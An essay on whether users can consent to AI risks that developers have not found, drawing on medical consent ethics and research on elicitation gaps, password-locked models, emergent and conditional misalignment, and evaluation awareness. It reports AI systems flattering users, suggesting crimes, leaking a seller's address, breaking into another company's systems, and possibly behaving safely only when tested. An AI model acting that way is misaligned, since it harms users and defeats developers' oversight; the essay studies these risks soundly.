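# Disclosing risks that the developers of an AI system do not yet know

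## Informed consent and three reasons a risk goes unmentioned

AI developers release systems before anyone knows everything those systems can do or all the ways they fail. Users bear part of any resulting harm, and so do people who never chose the system. Disclosing an unknown risk means telling people, before they accept a system, how much its developers have yet to learn about it. Medicine has long faced a version of this problem, since somebody has to be the first to take a new drug, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it is medical.

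In July 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT subscribers a new product called ChatGPT agent. An AI agent uses the same kind of language model as a chatbot but runs it in a loop, so that it can take one step after another without a new request each time, as Boston 25 News explained in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). On launch day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he would describe the product to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental". He would not yet use it for high-stakes purposes or with much personal information "until we have a chance to study and improve it in the wild", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent*. He also warned that, despite all the safeguards, there were risks that nobody could predict, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*. A subscriber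 who read these warnings would know to be careful, and roughly with what, but neither she nor, by Altman's account, OpenAI would know what might happen.

By the autumn of 2026 such offers were common. OpenAI launched "always-on" agents called dots (*Introducing dots*), which can work with more than 4,000 apps, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Anthropic opened a preview of an agent called Claude Duet and admitted that it can misjudge urgency and misread context, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies have conceded that even the best safeguards may not stop agents from doing things their users never authorised. Matt Robb, a Toronto reviewer of consumer technology, had already experienced this when he let Meta's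 agent Muse sell a keyboard for him. He told reporters he went into it "like a guinea pig". Muse accepted a buyer's offer and sent the man Robb's home address, and the buyer turned up outside the house late at night, Boston 25 News reported.

### What informed consent consists of

Informed consent is a competent person's free decision to allow something, made after hearing and understanding what matters to the decision. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Informed Consent*, the philosopher Nir Eyal treats it as a condition of legitimacy. A doctor who intervenes substantially in a competent adult's body or private sphere without informed consent acts impermissibly, even if the treatment would have helped.

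The definition has five parts. Competence is the ability to make the decision, which a nine-year-old on a parent's account lacks. Disclosure requires the doctor, researcher or developer to tell the person what bears on the choice. Understanding is what the person takes in, which can be much less than she heard. Eyal notes that many volunteers in placebo-controlled trials do not grasp that they may never receive the treatment under test. More disclosure can reduce understanding when listing every serious risk makes the form too long to follow. Voluntariness means that nobody forces or manipulates the person, and it is doubtful for an employee whose manager connects an agent to the whole team's inbox. Authorisation is the act that gives permission, such as a signature, a click, or holding still while a nurse approaches with a syringe.

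In Eyal's analysis, a person consents to an action "under a certain description", so the authorisation covers only what was described. For example, someone who tells an agent to sort his inbox has not authorised it to answer his landlord.

Eyal reviews seven reasons that philosophers have given for requiring consent in medicine, and some apply to software better than others. Those based on a person's special relation to her own body explain why forced treatment is wrong, but they have little relevance to an agent's access to her inbox. The argument from protection applies better. It assumes that people usually know their own interests best and guard them hardest. Critics reply that doctors often know better than a patient what will help her. That reply is weaker when applied to an AI developer, because the developer does not know what the agent will do either, while the user at least knows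 what is in her inbox and how much losing it would harm her. The concern with domination also applies. It starts from the patient's dependence on people who know far more than she does, and a person who gives an agent her email and passwords is in much the same position.

### How much a developer has to tell

Nobody can disclose every fact, so there has to be a rule for choosing which facts to disclose. Courts first set out the modern rules of informed consent about half a century ago. Patients sue over consent much less often than over ordinary malpractice, but the consent rules have changed professional norms in medicine far more directly, according to *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice* (Hall, 2024).

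Three competing standards define what a doctor must disclose. The professional standard requires what doctors in the field customarily disclose. The reasonable-person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent, so a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to weigh it before deciding. The individual standard requires what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own values, even if they are unusual. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent*, US states divide about evenly between the professional and reasonable-person standards for medical treatment, and only a few apply the individual standard.

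The three standards can require different warnings in the case of Robb's keyboard. If makers of agents do not customarily warn that an agent may give out a home address, the professional standard requires no warning. Any reasonable seller would want one. A woman who has moved to escape a violent former partner would want more, since revealing even the name of her town could put her in danger, and she might decide against using the agent because of a chance of disclosure that others would dismiss.

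The professional standard looks the weakest of the three for AI. Courts in the United States, England and Wales have moved away from it, partly because, as Eyal points out, even doctors have no settled convention on what to disclose. A product category a year or two old has had less time to form one. The individual standard suits a doctor with one patient, but a company with millions of subscribers cannot ask each of them what they care about. That leaves the reasonable person standard, though Eric Chwang argues that valid consent depends on what people need to know to decide, rather than what they would want to know.

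Under any standard of informed consent, the discloser chooses among facts it already has, so no standard settles what a developer should say about a failure it has not found.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In ordinary speech, a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. Technical uses are narrower and differ from one another. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five common meanings, including the unwanted event itself, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its badness. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which is close to the last of these.

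Decision theorists use "risk" to describe a state of knowledge. A person decides under risk when she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as with a bet on a fair die, where each face has a one in six chance. She decides under uncertainty when she knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. For example, a man who lends his bicycle to a new neighbour knows that it may come back intact, come back bent, or not come back, but he doesn't know how likely each outcome is.

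Under ignorance, the list of possible outcomes is itself incomplete. Suppose a woman letting her spare room has considered late rent, noise and broken crockery, but not that the lodger might register a company at her address, run it into debt and bring bailiffs to her door. In *Judgment and decision making with unknown states and outcomes*, Smithson calls the full list of starting points, options and outcomes the "sample space". A gap in it distorts the probabilities she assigns. If she gives a 90 per cent chance to a quiet tenancy, 7 to late rent and 3 to noise or breakages, these add up to 100 per cent and leave nothing for the bailiffs. She could reserve some probability for "anything else", but she can't work out how much from her list.

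The terms vary between fields. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, "decision under ignorance" refers to cases with no information about probabilities, even where the outcomes are clear. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) list other terms for related ideas, including "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" in economics and "state space uncertainty" in philosophy.

Hansson argues that almost all real decisions outside casinos are made under uncertainty, not under risk in the strict sense, where the probabilities are known. People simplify these decisions by treating their estimates as known probabilities, or their probable beliefs as certain ones. How far they may simplify depends on the stakes. In Hansson's example, a man has checked a revolver, found it empty and says he knows that it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether to pull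 the trigger, he may reasonably say no. Altman's advice to keep ChatGPT agent away from high-stakes work follows the same logic.

Hansson also points out that experts make mistakes, and that for an outsider the chance that the experts are wrong may be the larger part of the danger. If a developer reports that an agent leaks private data in one task out of ten thousand, a user has to add the chance that the tests missed something, which may well be greater than one in ten thousand.

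His later *Risk Analysis under Structural Uncertainty* (2018) extends the complaint to decisions, many of them about safety, in which people do not yet know their options or the possible consequences. AI involves many such decisions. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024), Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati argue that estimating a risk properly requires knowing the source of harm, who is exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. All three are hard to determine for a general-purpose system because people use it for tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. They say anyone can foresee that somebody will trick a code-writing model into producing malicious software, but this is a case of uncertainty because nobody could have estimated its probability before the model was in wide use. They leave cases of ignorance, in which nobody foresees the event at all, to later work.

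### How a language model comes by its abilities

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training starts with random parameters. A program runs the model on a passage from a huge collection of text and finds the probability *p* that the model gave to the word that actually comes next. The penalty is −log *p*, which is about 1.6 if *p* is 0.2 and about 0.2 if *p* is 0.8. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. Afterwards, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its output, and tasks such as programming exercises where a computer can check the result. No engineer writes a rule for translating Portuguese or for telling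 a duplicate file from an original. The developer chooses the data, the scoring and the amount of training, and the model's abilities result from the adjustments to its parameters.

AI developers have no specification for most of what a model can do, as a lift manufacturer has for a lift, so they have to find out by setting the model tasks and marking the results. They do aim for particular abilities, above all programming, so much of what they find is what they hoped for. But a test covers only the tasks that somebody thought to set. The result also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. With better elicitation, a model may manage a task that it failed a week earlier. Some behaviour is also emergent, meaning that nobody designed or predicted it and it appears with scale, further training or new uses.

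The gap between what developers test and what people run is wider with agents. Anthropic explains in *Trustworthy agents* that an agent's behaviour depends on its tools and surroundings as well as on the model. The same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a private phone, and nobody can test every combination in advance.

### Unforeseeable, unsought and undisclosed risks

A developer's warnings may omit a risk for one of three reasons. The risk may be unforeseeable, meaning that no reasonable inquiry at the time would have revealed it. It may be unsought, meaning that the developer did not know about it but would have found it through reasonable testing. Or it may be undisclosed, meaning that the developer knew of it or suspected it but left it out of the warnings.

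The same harm can go unmentioned for any of the three reasons. In *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, Anthropic mentions an agent that, when told to organise a user's files, might delete files it takes for duplicates. A hypothetical wedding photographer, Ines, gives an agent that instruction and loses a summer's worth of original photographs. Before she signed up, she had read that the agent "may behave in ways we have not yet seen".

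In one version of the story, the risk was undisclosed. A tester at the company had watched the agent do this to a colleague's holiday pictures and reported it, but the launch team left it out of the release notes because it had happened only once in several hundred runs. In another version, the risk was unsought. Nobody at the company had seen the fault, though an afternoon with a full memory card would have exposed it. The testers had tried the agent on folders of office documents, where two files with the same name are usually copies, and never on photographs, although the advertisements showed a photographer. In the third version, the risk was unforeseeable, at least in any form specific enough to test for. The testers tried the agent on thousands of photographs, and it sorted them correctly. Eight months after the release, a camera maker introduced a format that splits each picture between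 two nearly identical files, and the agent began throwing away half of every picture.

Ines read the same warning in all three cases. In the first, the company had seen the agent delete pictures, so the warning was false about the behaviour that hurt her. In the second, it was true only because nobody had tested the agent on photographs. In the third, which involved the new camera format, it was true and the company could have said little more. Ines cannot tell which case she is in without the company's test records.

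The ethics of medical consent treats concealment strictly and blameless ignorance more leniently. Eyal counts lies about pertinent matters as violations of informed consent, along with literally true statements that a doctor puts in Latin so that the patient won't understand them. Doctors may leave out trivial risks under any of the disclosure standards, and many bioethicists let them withhold some information when hearing about a symptom would itself cause it. Eyal reports that, on the usual view, a person can still give informed consent when side effects are unknown purely because research is at an early stage. That covers Ines's new camera format, but hardly a company that never tried photographs, because its ignorance came from its own choice of tests.

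Whether a risk is unsought or unforeseeable depends on how much testing is reasonable, and some harms are hard to classify. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent, which means 105 cases instead of the expected 100. Chance alone typically moves the count in a group of that size by nine or ten in either direction, so the five extra cases would not stand out. Researchers could search for this harm in good faith and miss it. A much larger study would find it, so the risk counts as unsought only if it was reasonable to ask for a study of that size.

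## How AI developers come to miss capabilities and failures in their own systems

Developers test their models before release and still miss capabilities and failures. A model may have an ability that no tester managed to bring out. Training may have produced behaviour that nobody thought to check for, or the model may fail in a situation that the tests did not cover.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound on ability

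When a model fails a task, either it lacks the ability or the tester asked in the wrong way. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks, and as possessing the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, telling a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French dictionary is not.

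On this definition, one prompt that works proves that a model has an ability, but failed prompts cannot prove that it lacks one, because the next might work. A model that solves 40 per cent of a set of problems may therefore be able to solve more. The score can also be too high, for instance if the answers were in the training data. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's score and the score it would get with better prompts, tools or training.

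An early example came from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to questions for text-davinci-002, a later model in the GPT-3 family. The model wrote out its reasoning, which they fed back in a second prompt that asked for the final answer. With no change to the model's parameters, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems with several steps, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K, a harder set of word problems.

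Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did not help everywhere, and on one set of common-sense questions accuracy fell slightly. On another set, StrategyQA, the model scored 12.7 per cent without step-by-step reasoning when Kojima and colleagues asked for the final answer in one way, and 54.3 per cent when they asked in another. A tester who had tried only the first wording would have badly underrated the model.

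Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so nobody needs to discover a prompt that makes them do it. A newer gap in developers' knowledge of their systems comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. The harness passes each new observation to the model, carries out the model's moves, and controls how much of its earlier work the model sees again.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the model's own notes. The Provider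 Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

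OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figures, but ARC Prize ran the September tests itself. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. But a score from one harness is misleading when read as a fact about the model alone. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, though the two figures came from different harnesses. Astra's 99.9 per cent is a ceiling only because the games have a top score, and on a task without one, somebody could always build a better harness.

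### Abilities that experimenters hid on purpose

Hidden abilities that arise naturally are hard to study because researchers have to find them first. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore created their own by training capable models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the answers of a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password, as an auditor would have to.

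Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one subject usually recovered the hidden ability in other subjects too, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

Training on poor answers from a weaker model worked less well, leaving the locked model short of its real ability however many answers the experimenters used. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a program rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the model's coding ability but did worse on difficult mathematics, where the locked model at first got so few attempts right that there was little to reward.

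This matters most for abilities that exceed the testers' own, since nobody can then write good examples. It also affects tests that developers have run. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested its Claude 3 model for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and that their own results make such a test weaker evidence.

Real hidden abilities may be harder to find than the ones in these experiments. A password is a simple switch, and the experimenters had trained the models to be good at the hidden tasks, which probably made the abilities easier to recover. When they trained small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking took two to four times as much data. The experiments also did not measure what a model could do with new tools. Other researchers, studying a different problem, later found that fine-tuning can accidentally produce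 something like a password.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley of the research group Truthful AI and his colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw without warning of it. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as one would expect. It also gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*. One such model suggested that a user fed up with her husband hire a contract killer. The rate of harmful answers reached 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

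Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. That is still high for a model whose training examples contained only code.

Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that it did not depend on code (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They trained models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and the advice from every field produced broad misbehaviour. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The effect also appeared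 when a program rewarded wrong answers during reinforcement learning.

They then looked for the cause inside the model and found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to toxic characters in text. Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. One plausible explanation is that the flawed examples push the model towards writing as the kind of character who would give such answers, and who would give bad answers on other subjects too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did, which suggests that the form of the examples matters as well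 as their subject.

Later replications make the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o, but of 12 models with public weights, only two showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six smaller models trained on risky or bad advice mixed with ordinary chat. Only one misbehaved to any significant degree, at a rate of 18 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that even in an affected model, the misbehaviour varies a good deal from question to question.

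Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave more widely. In five of the seven training runs where the wider misbehaviour appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. They conclude that good training practice can prevent the problem, but their results give some reason for doubt. When they used prompts designed to provoke bad answers, one of the two consistently affected models did about as badly after early stopping as after full training.

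A stronger reason is that fine-tuning can unintentionally teach a model to misbehave mainly when a prompt resembles the harmful part of its training data, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model never gave a harmful answer when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7 per cent of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, nine-tenths of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were good chat answers. The model misbehaved less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard questions, but 25 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for answers laid out as Python code. Further training on as many as 10,000 good answers did not remove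 the effect.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

"Emergent" also describes abilities that appear as models get larger. Developers often train small models first and extrapolate from them, and this fails if an ability is absent from every small model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei and colleagues, drew attention to such abilities, including some kinds of arithmetic and reasoning. Models scored no better than chance on these up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

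Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump may come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten words and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's accuracy is *p*¹⁰. That is 0.1 per cent when *p* is 0.5, 11 per cent when *p* is 0.8, and 60 per cent when *p* is 0.95. Even if the model's accuracy on each word improves steadily, the ability seems to appear suddenly on a chart of perfect answers.

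This explains some jumps but probably not all of them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already tried scores that give partial credit, and on three tasks the jump remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, argues that some smooth scores measure the wrong thing. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. A model can halve its Brier score without knowing anything about the questions. On four-option questions with the right answers spread evenly, a model that always gives option A 100 per cent averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25 per cent averages 0.75.

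Du and colleagues instead compare models by their average training penalty, the −log *p* described earlier. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports their finding that some abilities appear only once the penalty falls below a certain level, even under smooth scores. The same paper describes a different view, that models do these tasks by combining memory and knowledge of language with the examples in the prompt, so no new ability has emerged.

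Researchers still disagree about whether sudden jumps in ability come from how tasks are scored. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that the jumps vanish under better scoring and lists tasks where they persist, including some arithmetic and French–English translation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness as contested. Both sides could be right about different tasks. Even a jump that comes entirely from scoring can matter to users, who often need the whole job done correctly. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish a 50-step job without error about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time, including on jobs its developer does not want it to be able to do.

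### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some failures involve no new ability. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

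OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025. It explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked good separately. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

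OpenAI had run many tests on the update, including tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, as well as answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, a weakness it shared with the training it was supposed to check.

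Expert testers had also talked to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI's earlier explanation had not mentioned the testers' doubts.

### Why more tests may not help

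OpenAI also admitted that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had realised. Users of a general-purpose product keep finding uses that no test set contains, and even the known uses combine in too many ways to check. The roughly 4,000 apps available to OpenAI's dots make about eight million possible pairs and more than ten billion groups of three, without counting the different requests users could make. Testers can sample these combinations, but they learn little from the sample about uses that differ from it in important ways. ARC Prize describes much the same limitation in its own test, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

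Developers can also misread a failure after it has happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. It concluded only later that the models had been using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. By mid-September it had disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents*).

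Testing is also harder if a model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a powerful, misaligned model could behave safely during an evaluation even though it has the dangerous ability that the testers are looking for. Without any engineer arranging it, a model might learn during training to distinguish tests from real use, and behave safely only when a prompt looks like a test.

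Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file in one out of a hundred real jobs, but never in a job with the tidy folders and invented names that testers tend to use. A developer could run 10,000 such tests and see no deletions. Another 10,000 would not help, because they too would measure only how the agent behaves when the job looks like a test. Statistical estimates of rare failures would be misleading here because they assume that the tests resemble real use.

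Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can pass the standard questions and then misbehave when a prompt contains a small, innocent-looking cue. Their cues were fish and code, and they did not study whether models recognise tests, but signs of a test could plausibly work the same way. Tests that closely resemble real jobs would help, and so would fine-tuning, at least where testers have good examples to train on.

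### Which of these risks were unforeseeable

Whether a missed risk was unforeseeable or merely unsought often depends on the date. In 2020, OpenAI already knew that putting worked examples in a prompt raised GPT-3's scores, so it had reason to look for better prompts. But it had no particular reason to try "Let's think step by step", so it seems fair to call any risk it missed by not trying that prompt unforeseeable at the time. If a developer tested a model with only a single prompt today, any risk it missed as a result would be unsought.

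The harness gap is easier to classify. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products, and turning them on took little work. If a developer measured a dangerous ability with a harness that discards the model's reasoning, and then told the public that the ability was low, the remaining risk would be unsought. In the password experiments, the classification depends on whether good examples are available. Recovering a hidden ability takes little work when they are, so a developer ought to try, but if nobody can write them, a developer could make every reasonable effort and still miss the ability.

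Emergent misalignment was probably unforeseeable before Betley's team found it. Even Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, which made GPT-4o, called it surprising. But a company that has since fine-tuned a model on faulty code and tested it only on code has not looked for this risk. Hidden triggers are harder to judge, because a developer can write test prompts that resemble its own training data but may not know which of millions of examples are bad.

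A sudden jump in ability may be unforeseeable before training, although a developer who tracked the right score in smaller models might predict it. By release, the developer can test the finished model, and can hardly call the ability unforeseeable if it shows up under ordinary prompts.

OpenAI had not looked for the sycophancy, although its published rules for its models already discouraged it and the company had discussed the risk. A tester could have described some foolish plans and checked whether the model praised them. The case is close to one of a known but undisclosed risk because the testers were uneasy, but they had not worked out what was wrong. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance, and it later conceded that it had explained too little about the changes in the release notes.

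## Can a person consent to a risk that nobody can describe?

A user who accepts an AI system accepts the risks its developer has missed as well as the ones it has listed. Some philosophers deny that she can validly consent to the missing ones. Consent is valid when it succeeds in giving permission, so that something which would otherwise have wronged her no longer does. The sceptical argument runs as follows:

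1. To consent validly to something risky, a person must understand its material risks.
2. Nobody can understand a risk that nobody has identified.
3. Therefore nobody can validly consent to such a risk.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, treats the ability to take in information as a precondition of informed consent. Its example is a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ, and who has therefore hardly consented to losing it. A sceptic can ask why it should make a difference if the surgeon does not know either. A patient who loses a kidney to a side effect that no doctor has ever seen knew as little about it beforehand as the first patient knew about losing her organ.

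Several ethicists hold that patients cannot give informed consent to some treatments because those treatments involve ignorance that nothing can remove. Villiger (2024), in *Informed consent under ignorance*, describes this as an old challenge that ethicists have recently rediscovered. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) applies the challenge to AI products that change how they work after the customer has agreed to the terms. Customers cannot know when they agree how such a product will work months later.

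Stated this generally, the argument would also rule out consent in many cases where we ordinarily accept it. New drugs have side effects that turn up later, and nobody who takes a job, marries or has a child knows all the risks. *AI, Radical Ignorance* points out that people face the same ignorance in other fields and still seem able to give informed consent. The sceptic must either say that hardly anyone has ever consented to anything important, or explain what is worse about AI. A narrower conclusion, that a patient consents to the drug but not to its unknown side effect, is little use to the drug's maker if that side effect harms the patient.

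### Yampolskiy's argument about advanced AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer science professor who warns that AI could end humanity, argued in a podcast interview that people can't consent to advanced AI systems because they would have to understand what they were consenting to, and nobody can explain or predict these systems (*The Diary Of A CEO*, "These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030", 2025). He concluded that the companies building them are conducting unethical experiments on human subjects.

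He gave his reasons for calling AI unpredictable in an earlier paper, *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). It claims that even someone who knows the goals of a smarter-than-human system cannot precisely and consistently predict what it will do to reach them. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could always predict the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than she is.

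This proof concerns particular decisions, and consent rarely requires anyone to predict those. A patient can consent to surgery without knowing where the surgeon will cut next, because she knows what the surgeon is trying to do and how such operations usually turn out. Yampolskiy's conclusion about consent therefore needs a further premise, either that people cannot foresee even the broad range of outcomes or that they cannot be sure what the system is aiming at. The premise about aims is plausible, given that emergent misalignment surprised researchers at the company whose model showed it.

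The argument fits badly with the outcome he fears most, which is that everyone dies. People understand what that would mean, even though they don't know how likely it is or how it would happen. This makes it a case of uncertainty rather than ignorance, and a person who has heard of the danger can refuse to accept it. But nobody has asked her. That is a serious objection to building such systems, but it would be just as serious if somebody had calculated the risk precisely.

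### How much a person has to understand

Studies of clinical research often find that volunteers have a poor grasp of the risks, and even of the fact that a treatment is experimental. In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich argue that such consent can still be valid, contrary to the usual view. They say a volunteer need not understand everything that researchers have a duty to tell her. She has to know that somebody is asking for her permission, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be permitting. Researchers have a duty to disclose because withholding an important fact to get her consent would be an illegitimate way to control her decision, much as lying would be. If a researcher properly explains the risk of liver damage but she isn't paying attention, her consent can still be valid.

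This account seems to allow consent to unforeseeable risks. The user can know what she is permitting, and the developer has withheld nothing, since it did not know of the risk. If the developer knew of the risk and did not disclose it, her consent may not be valid.

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Tom Dougherty also separates the duty to inform from what the person understands. In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), he argues that what a person has permitted depends on the evidence about how to interpret her consent, not simply on what she had in mind. When Ines, the hypothetical photographer, told an agent to organise her files, the evidence supported reading this as permission to move and rename pictures, but nobody could fairly read it as permission to publish them, however vague her own thoughts were.

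In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a way of waiving particular claims against other people. A boxer, for example, can waive his claim not to be punched even though he cannot know which punches will land or how they will have affected him in 20 years. But he still has a claim against an opponent who puts metal in his gloves. Manson and O'Neill think consent cannot be fully specific, because any description of a procedure leaves out something that a longer one would include. They ask instead for honest communication that the person consenting can follow and assess.

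A sceptic can accept much of this and still deny that it applies to AI. The inattentive volunteer could have learned of the risk to her liver by paying attention, but a user cannot learn of a failure that nobody has identified. Even Millum and Bromwich require a person to know what she is permitting, which is hard when an agent can reach thousands of apps and its developer keeps changing it. Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a waiver of particular claims, and someone who waives every claim arising from anything an agent may ever do does not waive particular claims. Their account therefore helps a developer who asks permission to sort photographs more than one who asks permission to manage a user's affairs.

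Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, gives another reason to doubt that a person can consent to a risk nobody can describe. He holds that consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does, so ignorance can undermine a person's consent while leaving her decision autonomous. Someone who signs up for an experimental agent out of curiosity could therefore choose autonomously without consenting to whatever follows. But Taylor concludes that doctors should give patients the opportunity to see the relevant information that is available. A developer can do the same for users, even if it has little information to offer.

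According to Taylor, false beliefs can also undermine consent. This matters for risks the developer has not looked for. If a user assumes that the developer has tested its agent on photographs, and it has not, she is mistaken about what she is accepting.

### What a person can know about an unknown risk

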